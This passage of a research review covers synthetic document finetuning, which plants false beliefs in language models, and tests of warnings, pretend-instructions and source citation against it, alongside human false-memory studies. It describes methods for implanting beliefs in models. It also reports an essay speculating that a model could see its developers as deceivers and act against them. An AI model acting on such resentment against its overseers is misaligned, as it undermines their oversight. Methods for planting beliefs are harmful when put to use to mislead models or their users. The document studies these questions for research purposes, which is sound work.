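Later work used real web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's address before its text, then finished training on text without addresses. It reports consistent gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion across nine tasks. Labels giving the topic, the format or a score for educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed.

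Quality scores did not help as addresses did, which suggests that addresses do not help by indicating how good a page is. They may help the model predict a site's style and typical content. But neither the scores nor the nine tasks were designed to measure whether a model believes false pages less.

Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A model always trained with addresses may likewise be worse at judging a page without one. This matters because training pages can often be labelled, but a user's question usually doesn't include the sources of the facts needed to answer it.

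### Documents that declare themselves false

Slocum and colleagues looked for the same kind of discounting in synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Changing how credible the people and institutions in their documents seemed had made no clear difference, so they tried much more obvious signals.

One warning was a short notice at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third, deliberately ridiculous notice read "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". The researchers also put warnings into training conversations, in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

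Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt set out the false account, labelled it false and also told the model to act as if it were true. They removed this prompt before testing. In another version, they put a similar instruction at the top of plain documents.

| Signal during training | Egregious facts | More plausible facts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the top of a document, whether short, detailed or absurd | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
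| Warning inside a conversation | Weaker belief | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, in a document | No belief | Weaker when the model compares both full accounts |
| Instruction to pretend, in a conversation's system prompt | No belief | No belief |

When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and identified the documents as false. During training, the models either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

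A meaningless string worked in implicit meta-learning, while an explicit warning mostly failed in SDF. One difference is that believing a definition tagged "wembit" made the model worse at predicting the answers to other questions. In SDF, nothing in the training data contradicts the 40,000 documents that carry the warning, and they all agree with one another, so believing one makes the next easier to predict. The documents therefore count as reliable sources by the standard that mattered in the tag experiments.

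Even plain negation has a limited effect on what a model learns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their second stage alone, replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about that person's life, such as which country they lived in.

Repetition may also matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning makes each document count for a fifth of its normal weight. Then 40,000 documents would have the effect of 8,000, which is within the range where Slocum and colleagues saw plausible facts take hold. Egregious facts keep benefiting from more documents, so the discount would weaken them most, and they are the ones that the warnings did weaken. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a few thousand documents. If warnings then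 blocked plausible facts too, the model was already discounting the source in the original experiment, but too little to block those facts.

### Why pretending blocked the false fact

Slocum and colleagues suggest that when the model is instructed to pretend, training changes a part of it that handles role-play and leaves the part that answers sincerely as it was. The model would then revert to the sincere part when the system prompt is removed. On this view, plain documents offer less protection because the model isn't playing a character when it learns from them. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not locate a role-playing part or show that the training had changed it.

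A more mundane explanation is that the model had little to learn from the conversations. A chat model whose system prompt contains the false account and an instruction to go along with it will probably give the planted answers before any training. Training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.95 at p = 0.05 but only 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a model that already gives the planted answers with high probability would change much less.

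Having the claim in context can't fully explain the result, because the detailed notice also summarised the false account and training still implanted the plausible facts. Sutradhar and Roger's model, when trained on tagged documents alone, also often asserted the false facts without the tag. The instruction to go along with the claim and a format in which chat models usually follow instructions seem to be needed too.

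A difference between the training and test prompts isn't enough by itself to remove a planted belief either. Slocum and colleagues' usual tag is also absent in testing, yet the belief survives.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the instruction to pretend but leaving the false account out of the system prompt. The model would then have to learn the details from the conversations. If it still gave the true answer in testing, role-play would be the better explanation. If it gave the false answer, it had probably kept the true one earlier because the conversations left it so little to learn.

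### Models that know about fabricated documents

Future models may know from their training data that developers plant facts in this way. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF, with references to the facts in their tests removed. When they then planted a false fact as usual, the model believed it as much as models without the extra training did. Putting the post in the system prompt of models that had already learned a false fact made no difference either.

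This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the same researchers' experiments on document diversity, models trained on paraphrases were much worse at working out a claim's consequences. To resist planted facts, a model would have to work out such a consequence, inferring from "developers sometimes train models on fabricated documents" that "the document I am learning from may be one of them". The researchers don't report that the trained model could make this inference.

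The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that more capable models will distinguish fabricated training documents from genuine ones. It discusses a related practice, in which developers add synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. These texts are machine-written and nothing else in the corpus refers to them, so a perceptive model could work out that they are fabricated. The essay cites implicit meta-learning as evidence that models would then learn from them differently. It also speculates that a model might come to see its developers as people who had deceived it, and behave accordingly.

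The evidence for the different parts of that argument is uneven. There is good evidence that models can spot fabricated documents when asked. The original Llama 3.3 70B rated Slocum and colleagues' documents on most subjects as very likely machine-written, often with scores nearly as high as those for documents with an explicit warning. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the documents as more synthetic after a revision meant to remove signs of machine writing.

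But Llama still learned from the documents it had rated as artificial. Models that had learned a false fact rated documents about it as more realistic than the original model did, and for some plausible facts they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Training may have made the style more familiar or the content seem less suspicious.

It is unknown whether a much stronger model would behave differently. In a reply to critics, the essay's author notes that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per fact, whereas alignment pretraining has used 11 billion. The author adds that Llama already represents egregious planted facts differently from genuine knowledge, and suggests that a model with a more coherent picture of the world might treat more of its synthetic training data that way. One commenter objects that, to do this, a model would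 need either to be aware of its situation during pretraining or to remember the documents in detail later and reason about them. The commenter also doubts that a model would expect its training data to contain no synthetic text.

None of these experiments measured whether models resent developers for planting false claims. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models believed the claims.

#### Telling the model

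A natural response to the worry about deception is to tell models that developers use such documents. Commenters on the essay favour this for synthetic stories, which don't have to claim to be true. Wang and colleagues also recommend disclosure if anyone uses SDF outside research.

The warning experiments suggest that the documents would usually still work after disclosure, at least for plausible content in a model of Llama's size. But the wording could matter a lot. If a developer presented the documents as a role to play, the model might learn nothing lasting, as happened in the pretending conversations.

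There is less reason to think that disclosing the false training would help a model find the planted facts. Slocum and colleagues' models kept most of their planted facts after a warning that they had been trained on false information, and a general warning could lead a model to reject more true facts as well as more planted ones. A more demanding test would be to plant 100 false facts, tell the model through further training that 50 of them are false, and see whether it then rejects the other 50 while keeping true facts learned at the same time.

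### Naming the source afterwards

Ordinary pretraining does little to train a model to link a fact to the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach this directly. They built 100,000 short documents from facts such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", all about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", combined the first three letters of its subjects' surnames.

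The researchers trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions and cite the supporting document, using only half of the documents. The test questions came from the other half, so the model had been trained on those documents and their identifiers but not on citing them.

The results depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. Placing it once at the beginning or end of a document mostly failed, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked, but added about 80 per cent more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model could still learn to cite with the identifier only at the end if the researchers trained it to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

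| Identifier, repeated after every sentence | Correct answers | Correct source, when the answer was correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of surnames | 88.8% | 47.3% | about 42% |
| Random eight-digit number | 95.9% | 39.8% | about 38% |

The last column multiplies the other two. The researchers limited the model to identifiers that occurred in its training data, but with 100,000 documents to choose from, a random guess would almost never be right. The 39.8 per cent for random-number identifiers is better evidence that the model had linked facts to their sources than the surname result, because surname identifiers contain a clue. A question about Lora Johnston, for example, points to documents with "joh" in their names.

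When Khalifa and colleagues copied each fact into several documents, the model answered more questions correctly but did not cite sources any more accurately. Citations improved only when they repeated the same document with its sentences in a different order. SDF spreads each planted claim over thousands of different documents, which teaches the claim very well but may be a poor way to teach a model which documents the claim came from.

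More recent work uses real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and new documents. Their method, Active Indexing, trains the model to recall the facts in a given source and to name the source of a given fact. It raised citation precision on every task they evaluated, by up to 30.2 percentage points, compared with only attaching an identifier to each document. Performance was still improving when the added training text reached 16 times the size of the original.

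These scores measure whether the cited document supports the answer. A false document can support a false answer, so a model could score highly by citing a fabricated cookery manual for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Khalifa and colleagues' corpus can't show how a model handles unreliable sources, because its people are all invented and no document contradicts another. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found no studies in which models check facts by citing sources from memory, and takes this as a sign that researchers don't yet consider models reliable enough for it.

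Someone with access to the training data can trace a claim without asking the model where it came from. The simplest way is to search the data for text that supports the claim, although a match doesn't show that the model learned the claim from that text. Influence functions estimate how the model's output would change if a given document had been missing from training. These methods might find the fabricated documents behind the cake claim, but they would work equally well on a model that stored no information about where it learned the claim, so their success isn't evidence of source memory. A chatbot's citation of a web page it has just retrieved isn't evidence of source memory either.

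Researchers could combine the two lines of work to test whether source memory would help a model reject planted facts. They could give every training document an identifier, including the fabricated ones, and teach the model to cite using only genuine documents. They could then tell it which identifiers belonged to fabricated documents. If the model stopped asserting the planted facts but kept asserting the true ones it had learned alongside them, it would be using its memory of their source. If it cited the right documents but still asserted the planted facts, its source memory would be working without affecting its beliefs.

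## Comparison with human false memory and source monitoring

People also know many things without remembering where they learned them, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. They can come to believe, sometimes with great confidence, in events that never happened. Psychologists have studied both failures for decades, and some of their experiments closely resemble planting false facts in a model.

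### How people judge where a memory came from

The main theory, from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), is that people infer where a memory came from by looking at its qualities. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, explains that a memory typically has no tag marking it as a dream, a thought or something seen. It has features such as colours, places, people and emotions, and some of these come back when the person thinks of the event.

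Memories from different sources tend to have different features. Memories of imagined events usually contain less detail about sights, times and places than memories of perceived events, and more trace of the mental effort that went into imagining them. A memory rich in visual detail therefore tends to feel like something seen. People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing. If a mistake would be costly, they may check more slowly by looking for other relevant facts. Someone with a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party might then recall that Frank was out of town that week.

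Errors are unavoidable because the features overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some real events, so any standard of vividness a person sets for calling a memory real will let in some dreams and exclude some real events. d′ describes this situation, with vividness as the evidence and the person's standard as the threshold. Poor attention during the event, similar sources and a hurried test make errors more likely.

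According to this theory, human memory is like a model's weights in that neither contains a list of sources. A model could identify planted facts if some feature tended to differ between them and genuine knowledge, and if the model relied on that feature. Probes have found a few possible features, such as traces of training order. There is much less evidence that models use them without being trained to.

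### False memories of words and events

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had 30 students listen to 16 lists of 15 words. Every word on a list was closely associated with one missing word. For example, one list contained "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". The students tried to recall half of the lists and did arithmetic after the others. They then took a recognition test, on which they also said whether they remembered hearing each word or only knew that it had been on a list.

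| Word on the test | Judged to have been heard | Said to be remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Heard, list followed by arithmetic | 65% | 41% |
| Missing word from such a list | 72% | 38% |
| Ordinary word from a list not heard | 11% | 2% |
| Missing word from a list not heard | 16% | 3% |

The students could not distinguish the missing words from the ones they had heard. When they did arithmetic after hearing the words, d′ between the two kinds of word was about −0.2, meaning they were slightly more likely to accept a missing word than one they had heard. They also claimed to remember hearing the missing words about as often as the real ones. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people presumably think of the missing word while listening and later mistake that thought for something they heard.

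The effect varies greatly with the material. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce it. At least 60 per cent of participants had a false memory with the most effective lists, but only about a tenth recalled the missing word with the list for "king".

False memories of events can come from information that people receive afterwards. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed students 30 slides of a car accident in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. They then asked a question that mentioned the sign in passing, naming the wrong sign for half of the students. About 20 minutes later, the students chose between two slides, one with each sign. Students whose question named the correct sign chose correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent of those whose question named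 the wrong one. If the misleading question had only made students forget the sign, they would have guessed and been right about half the time.

A result below 50 per cent doesn't show what happened to the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) showed people a man using a tool such as a hammer, told some of them it was a screwdriver, and then asked whether it had been a hammer or a wrench. Because the suggested tool was not an option, anyone who still remembered the hammer could choose it. Across six experiments, misled participants were right about 72 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent. When the choice included the suggested tool, the figures were 37 and 72 per cent. The original memory had mostly survived, much as the original answers survived in the edited models that Holmov and colleagues repaired with a mask. Later experiments with other tests found some memory loss,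 so psychologists continued to disagree about how much of the effect it explains.

According to Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, people are more likely to adopt a false detail if it arrives after a delay, concerns something inconspicuous or appears in a subordinate clause. Warning people about misinformation, or attributing it to an unreliable source, makes them less likely to adopt it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) seems to work differently, since Slocum and colleagues found that direct statements helped and that the apparent credibility of the people in the documents made no clear difference.

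### Asking where a memory came from

The wording of a memory test can greatly change how suggestible people appear. In *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed participants a picture and then gave them a text about it, which for some participants mentioned objects that were not in the picture. On a yes-or-no test of whether each object had been in the picture, the misled participants wrongly said yes more often than the others. Another group had to say whether they had seen each object in the picture, read about it in the text, both or neither, and the misleading text had no such effect on them.

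According to the source-monitoring account, people asked a yes-or-no question can accept an object because it feels familiar, whether they saw it or read a description of it. When asked about the source, they look for features that distinguish a picture from a text. They therefore had the information needed to tell the two apart, but didn't use it when answering the yes-or-no question.

*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people. This is a demanding test because older adults generally find source monitoring harder than students do.

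Asking people about the source has limited benefit. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, points out that Lindsay and Johnson presented the misleading text immediately after the picture, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. Also, one of the two tests allows only yes or no, while the other gives an unsure participant three alternatives to saying that an item was only in the picture. In experiments by Zaragoza and Lane (1994), people sometimes said they had seen suggested objects even when asked about the source.

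### False facts learned from stories

Planted facts usually concern the world in general, such as how concrete repairs itself, while the eyewitness studies concern one particular event. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, provide a closer comparison. Participants read short stories that stated facts correctly, misstated them or left them out. For example, a character might say that sailors use a compass to navigate by the stars, when the correct instrument is a sextant. Participants then took a general knowledge test.

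Reading a false statement in a story made people more likely to give it as their answer, even though they knew the story was fiction. Many also said they had known the answer before the experiment, including some who recognised it from the story. A model could make the same mistake by correctly reporting that a claim appeared in its recent training and still treating it as something it had known all along.

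In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) studied how repetition affects belief in statements that people know are false. Participants rated how interesting various statements were, then judged the truth of a larger set that included some of the same statements. People generally judge repeated statements to be truer, probably because they are easier to process (an effect called fluency). The researchers found this even for false statements about facts that participants knew, as shown by a test at the end. For example, a participant who knew that Scottish men wear kilts could still rate the statement that the garment is called a sari as truer after reading it once before.

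They compared two explanations. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the right fact, F the probability that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true". If people consult their knowledge first and use fluency only when it fails, the probability of accepting a false statement is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

If fluency can settle the answer before they consult their knowledge, it is

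F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

In an invented example, K = 0.8, G = 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Both formulas give a 10 per cent chance of accepting the statement when it is new. After repetition, the chance rises to 12 per cent under the knowledge-first formula and 28 per cent under the fluency-first formula. The fluency-first formula fitted the participants' answers better, and participants sometimes failed to use knowledge they had.

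### Warnings and training in source monitoring

Warnings help people in some conditions. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Blank and Launay (2014) in which telling people afterwards that they had received misinformation roughly halved its effect. But a warning can also make people reject true memories, which psychologists call the "tainted truth" effect. Similarly, the invented Model A labelled more facts as planted after a warning, including true ones.

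Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories they were about to read contained errors, but these students relied on the stories as much as students who received no warning. Students were less suggestible, though not immune, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. This suggests that readers can check a story against what they know but don't do so unprompted.

Interviewers rarely know which details of a witness's account are false, so researchers have looked for methods that don't require identifying them. One is to teach people that memories have different sources and can be wrong. Such lessons worked in earlier experiments that Bücken and colleagues review. In Spearing and colleagues (2025), a short educational video raised participants' accuracy from about 59 to 64 per cent on items they had been misled about. Oeberst and colleagues (2021) had persuaded between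 27 and 56 per cent of participants, depending on the technique, that an invented childhood event had happened. After two sessions of this kind of instruction, the rate fell back to its starting level of 15 to 25 per cent.

Bücken and colleagues tried a more active form of training on a different kind of false memory. Participants first said which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed each participant five events and claimed that the participant had confirmed all of them. The participant had denied one, either losing their swimming trunks at a pool or breaking something valuable in a shop. Participants then imagined each event and rated how strongly they believed it had happened and how well they remembered it.

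Of 294 participants, 44 now believed the false event had happened but did not remember it, and another 10 claimed to remember it. The next day, half of the remaining participants watched a video about sources of memory and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The others had an unrelated lesson and played Tetris.

| Report of the false event | Source training (137 people) | Unrelated training (139 people) |
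|---|---|---|
| False belief | 20.4% | 22.3% |
| False memory | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Either of these, with extra details | 13.1% | 11.5% |

The training made no clear difference, and false reports rose in both groups. The study could not rule out a small benefit, since the 90 per cent confidence interval for reports with extra details includes a reduction from 11.5 to about 8 per cent, but it excludes the halving that the researchers had hoped for. The false suggestion appeared to come from the participants' own earlier answers, whereas in the successful studies it had come from other people or from texts. Practice in telling sources apart may help little when the false claim seems to come from oneself.

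Planted facts in a model are much more like the false beliefs in this study than the false memories. A model that asserts that Kansas passed an abortion amendment accepts a claim about the world, which doesn't require remembering an event.

### Human memory tests given to language models

Researchers have begun giving models tests from this literature. In the experiments below, the words or facts are in the model's context, where it can usually still read them. The experiments therefore test how a model uses a list it has just received, and they cannot show whether it recognises a fact from its training documents.

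#### Who supplied the word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell their own words from a user's. Reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish what one has perceived from what one has imagined. The researchers gave six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families the first word of a pair. In some trials they also supplied the second word for the model to copy, and in others the model made up its own. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

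When this question came immediately, every model identified its own words perfectly. Results for supplied words varied, and one small Gemma model was right only 47.9 per cent of the time in one version. Some errors arose because models wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one, so the question about its source hardly made sense. But this doesn't explain the small Gemma's result, since it was right only 53.5 per cent of the time even when it had copied the word correctly.

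In the second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. The conversation continued throughout.

| Average accuracy | Words supplied by the user | The model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Told whether each answer was right | 56.5% | 56.7% |

The models now seemed much better at identifying supplied words mostly because they favoured the answer "supplied". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76.3 per cent of supplied words and 61.5 per cent of their own, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. With feedback, d′ was about 0.3, so on average feedback removed the preference without improving discrimination.

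The models behind these averages differed widely. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each conversation. Without feedback, it was near zero for most models but 2.0 for Llama 3.3 70B in the shorter conversations. Feedback raised that model's score to about 2.3, but its confidence then became a misleading guide to whether it was right. With feedback, the smallest Gemma began giving reversed answers and scored about −0.95. A reliably negative d′ means that a model's answers still carry information about the source, even though they tend to be wrong.

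People doing similar tasks also tend to attribute imagined words to the outside world. Ranjan and colleagues regard the advantage for supplied words as consistent with the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items have richer detail. However, a tendency to answer "supplied" would produce the same advantage even without a difference in detail. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded that length, the model would have lost the earliest pairs altogether, which is different from confusing two sources.

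#### Missing words and recombined facts

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 eight of Roediger and McDermott's word lists, 120 words in all. The model recognised every word on the lists, even after doing arithmetic. It also accepted 11.4 per cent of the associated words left off the lists and 5.3 per cent of other unlisted words. Two smaller open models, from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, rejected all of the associated words left off the lists.

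The GPT-4.1 result only weakly resembles the human effect, although Cao and colleagues describe the two as highly consistent. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted missing words at least as often as real ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted about one in nine missing words and all the real ones. An associated list also shifted the evidence for a missing word by about 1.6 for the students (z(0.72) − z(0.16)) but only about 0.4 for GPT-4.1 (z(0.114) − z(0.053)), though the two comparison groups of words are not quite equivalent.

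Another of their experiments produced many more errors. The model studied made-up pairings of objects and locations, then judged whether particular pairs had appeared. Some objects had one location and others had up to 20. Each false pair combined an object and a location that had both appeared, but never together.

| Locations per object | Real pairs accepted | Recombined pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
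| 1 | 97.0% | 16.9% | about 2.8 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 52.5% | about 2.2 |

The model retained the real pairs but became less able to reject new combinations of familiar parts. If something similar happens with facts in the weights, a model trained on many documents about Roman concrete might accept invented claims that combine their contents. To find out, the researchers would have to plant the facts through training.

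#### When exact lookup is removed

The most informative comparison comes from hybrid models, which keep two records of the text they read. The attention part stores separate vectors for each earlier token, so the model can look up particular words. The recurrent part compresses the text into a fixed-size state that it updates as it reads. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a passage, then deleted one of these records before asking a question.

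The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at looking up items when they had only the attention record, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, however, they usually still answered in French if the passage had told them to. With only the attention record, they could name French as the required language but answered in English.

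The researchers then gave the models a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream" and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had appeared. With only the attention record, the models correctly said no. With only the recurrent state, they often said yes, although they seldom accepted unrelated words. They also often accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", but seldom when only one part of "sunlight" had appeared. People make the same kind of error, combining parts of two things they have seen.

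Here the mechanisms may also be broadly similar. People and the recurrent state both seem to retain the general meaning and parts of a list better than its exact items. Deleting a record puts the model in an unusual condition, which could itself cause some errors. Afendulev and colleagues checked for this with facts and language by pairing the attention record from one passage with the recurrent state from another. The models took the fact from one and the language from the other in at least 99 per cent of cases. This check did not cover the false "yes" answers.

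Like the recurrent state, a model's weights combine information from many texts without storing each text separately. Planted facts might therefore produce the same errors, but this would need its own test because training changes the weights through gradients, whereas the recurrent state changes as the model reads.

### How far the comparison holds

People and models often give similar wrong answers, but for most of the points below there is little evidence that they do so for the same reason.

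| | People | Models with planted facts | Extent of the likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Plausible falsehoods are easier to plant | Plausible falsehoods are easier to plant | Outcome; mechanism unknown |
| Repetition | Makes statements seem truer | Makes models more likely to assert them | Outcome, perhaps part of the mechanism |
| Warnings | Help in some conditions | Usually fail for plausible facts | Outcome in some conditions |
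| Confabulated support | People add invented details | Models give supporting details | Outcome only |
| Source loss | People forget or misjudge the source | Models can rarely name it | Outcome only |
| Asking about the source | Often reduces errors | Not properly tested | Unknown |

**Plausibility.** Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997) tried to plant two childhood events in 20 people. Three came to remember getting lost in a shopping centre, and none remembered having an enema. In the source-monitoring framework, an implausible memory can prompt a slower and more careful check. Asking Qwen3-32B to reason for longer did not consistently reduce its belief in planted facts, so a similar check may not explain the plausibility effect in SDF. A simpler possible explanation is that the true answer already has a high probability, which training has to overcome. The two formulas from the repetition study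 suggest a way to investigate this. If the model gives the planted answer only when it fails to retrieve the true one, the planted answer's success should depend heavily on how well the model has learned the true answer. If the planted answer can come first, the model should sometimes give it even when the true one is easily available.

Repetition makes a sentence easier for a person to process and more predictable for a model, so the mechanisms may be similar. However, people seem to mistake ease of processing for a sign of truth, whereas synthetic document finetuning (SDF) directly trains a model to produce the claim, which the model could do without judging whether it is true. The amount of repetition needed also differs greatly. Reading a claim once can slightly change how true a person later rates it, while SDF usually takes thousands of documents to make a model assert a claim consistently.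 A fairer comparison would measure small changes in both, such as the change in a model's probability of answering "true" after it trains on a single sentence.

Readers in Marsh and Fazio's experiments and models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments both absorbed plausible errors despite being warned in advance that the texts contained errors. The readers absorbed fewer when they had to check each sentence. Ordinary training only requires a model to predict the next token, so it includes no separate step for checking sentences. Researchers could add one by having the model assess each document in writing before training on it. It is unknown whether this would reduce uptake of false claims, since the model can already identify a disclaimer when asked but still learns the claim.

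**Confabulated support.** In the childhood study, half of the people who initially accepted the false event added details that the researchers had not given them. A model that defends a planted fact can look similar, as when the Kansas model explained the vote by rural turnout. But that detail came from the fictional account on which the researchers had based its training documents, so the model may have recalled it accurately. To measure confabulation in the human sense, researchers would have to count only the details in a model's answers that do not appear in those documents. They would need the same count for genuine knowledge, because a model can also invent supporting details for a true claim.

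People often remember a fact but forget where they learned it. Ordinary training may never give a language model a usable link between a fact and the document it came from. Khalifa and colleagues got models to cite their sources only by adding identifiers to the documents and training the models to use them. A person who has forgotten the source and a model that never stored it may both answer that they have always known the fact, but a reminder of the occasion could help only the person.

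If Lindsay and Johnson's result held for models, an inspector could reduce false answers just by changing the question. Telling a model that it was trained on something false is a poor substitute for their method, because it supplies a reason for doubt, whereas their participants had to compare sources without any warning that the text was wrong. A proper test would ask the model whether each claim came from its general knowledge, recent documents, both or neither, and only then ask for the answer. It would also have to include true claims, since the source question alone could make a model more hesitant about everything.

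### Remembering the occasion of learning

The most important difference is that people may remember learning something. A reader might recall seeing a claim about Roman concrete on a train last week, in a friend's magazine. The reader could then assess the claim by considering whether the magazine is reliable or asking the friend to confirm what it said. Johnson and Mitchell describe the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, as binding such details into a single memory.

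An ordinary language model has no comparable record of a training step. Each step only adjusts the weights, and later steps alter the same weights. The traces that remain are indirect and do not amount to a memory of a particular document. They include a direction in the activations that reflects training order, a constant shift towards the subject of the training, and unusual confidence in an edited answer.

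This difference is easy to exaggerate. People have forgotten when and where they learned most of what they know, and even a vivid recollection can be false, as with the students who "remembered" hearing words that were never presented. The best human comparison for a planted fact is therefore a false belief acquired long ago from a forgotten source. Eyewitness experiments tend to make human source memory look better because they usually test people within hours or days.

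### Proposal: one experiment for people and models

Researchers could compare people and models directly by teaching both the same claims from the same kinds of document, then testing them without the documents. The proposed material is 160 little-known claims, half true and half false. The researchers would match the true and false claims for plausibility, using ratings from people who had not read the documents and probabilities from the model before it was trained on them.

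1. Each person and each copy of the model learns 80 of the claims, half true and half false. The other 80 are controls, and the assignment varies so that every claim is sometimes taught and sometimes not.
2. Half of the taught claims appear in encyclopedia articles and half in short stories. People read one document per claim, while the model trains on many versions. The researchers adjust the number of versions until both groups accept the false claims about equally often.
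3. Some people take the test after a day and others after six months. Some copies of the model take it immediately and others after further training on ordinary text.
4. In one version of the test, participants rate each claim on a four-point scale from false to true. In the other, they first say whether they met it in an article from the study, a story from the study, somewhere else or nowhere. Both questions have four options, which avoids the difference in format between Lindsay and Johnson's two tests.
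5. Half of the people and half of the model copies first practise naming sources, with feedback, on a separate set of claims.

The 80 untaught claims let us calculate d′ for recognition, and the taught truths let us calculate d′ for truth among equally recent claims. The choice between articles and stories measures source attribution. If people's advantage comes from remembering the reading, people should name sources much better than models after a day, and the gap should shrink over six months. If practice greatly helps the models, they already had usable traces of the source but had not learned to report them.

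The effect of asking about the source would appear in how people and models judge the taught claims. The following numbers are invented.

| Test | Taught truths accepted | Taught falsehoods accepted | d′ for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth question alone | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Source question first, helpful result | 78% | 30% | 1.30 |
| Source question first, general caution | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

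In the last two rows, acceptance of the falsehoods falls by the same amount, but the ability to tell true claims from false ones improves only in the row with the helpful result. The other row is the tainted truth effect. Testing only false claims would not reveal this difference.
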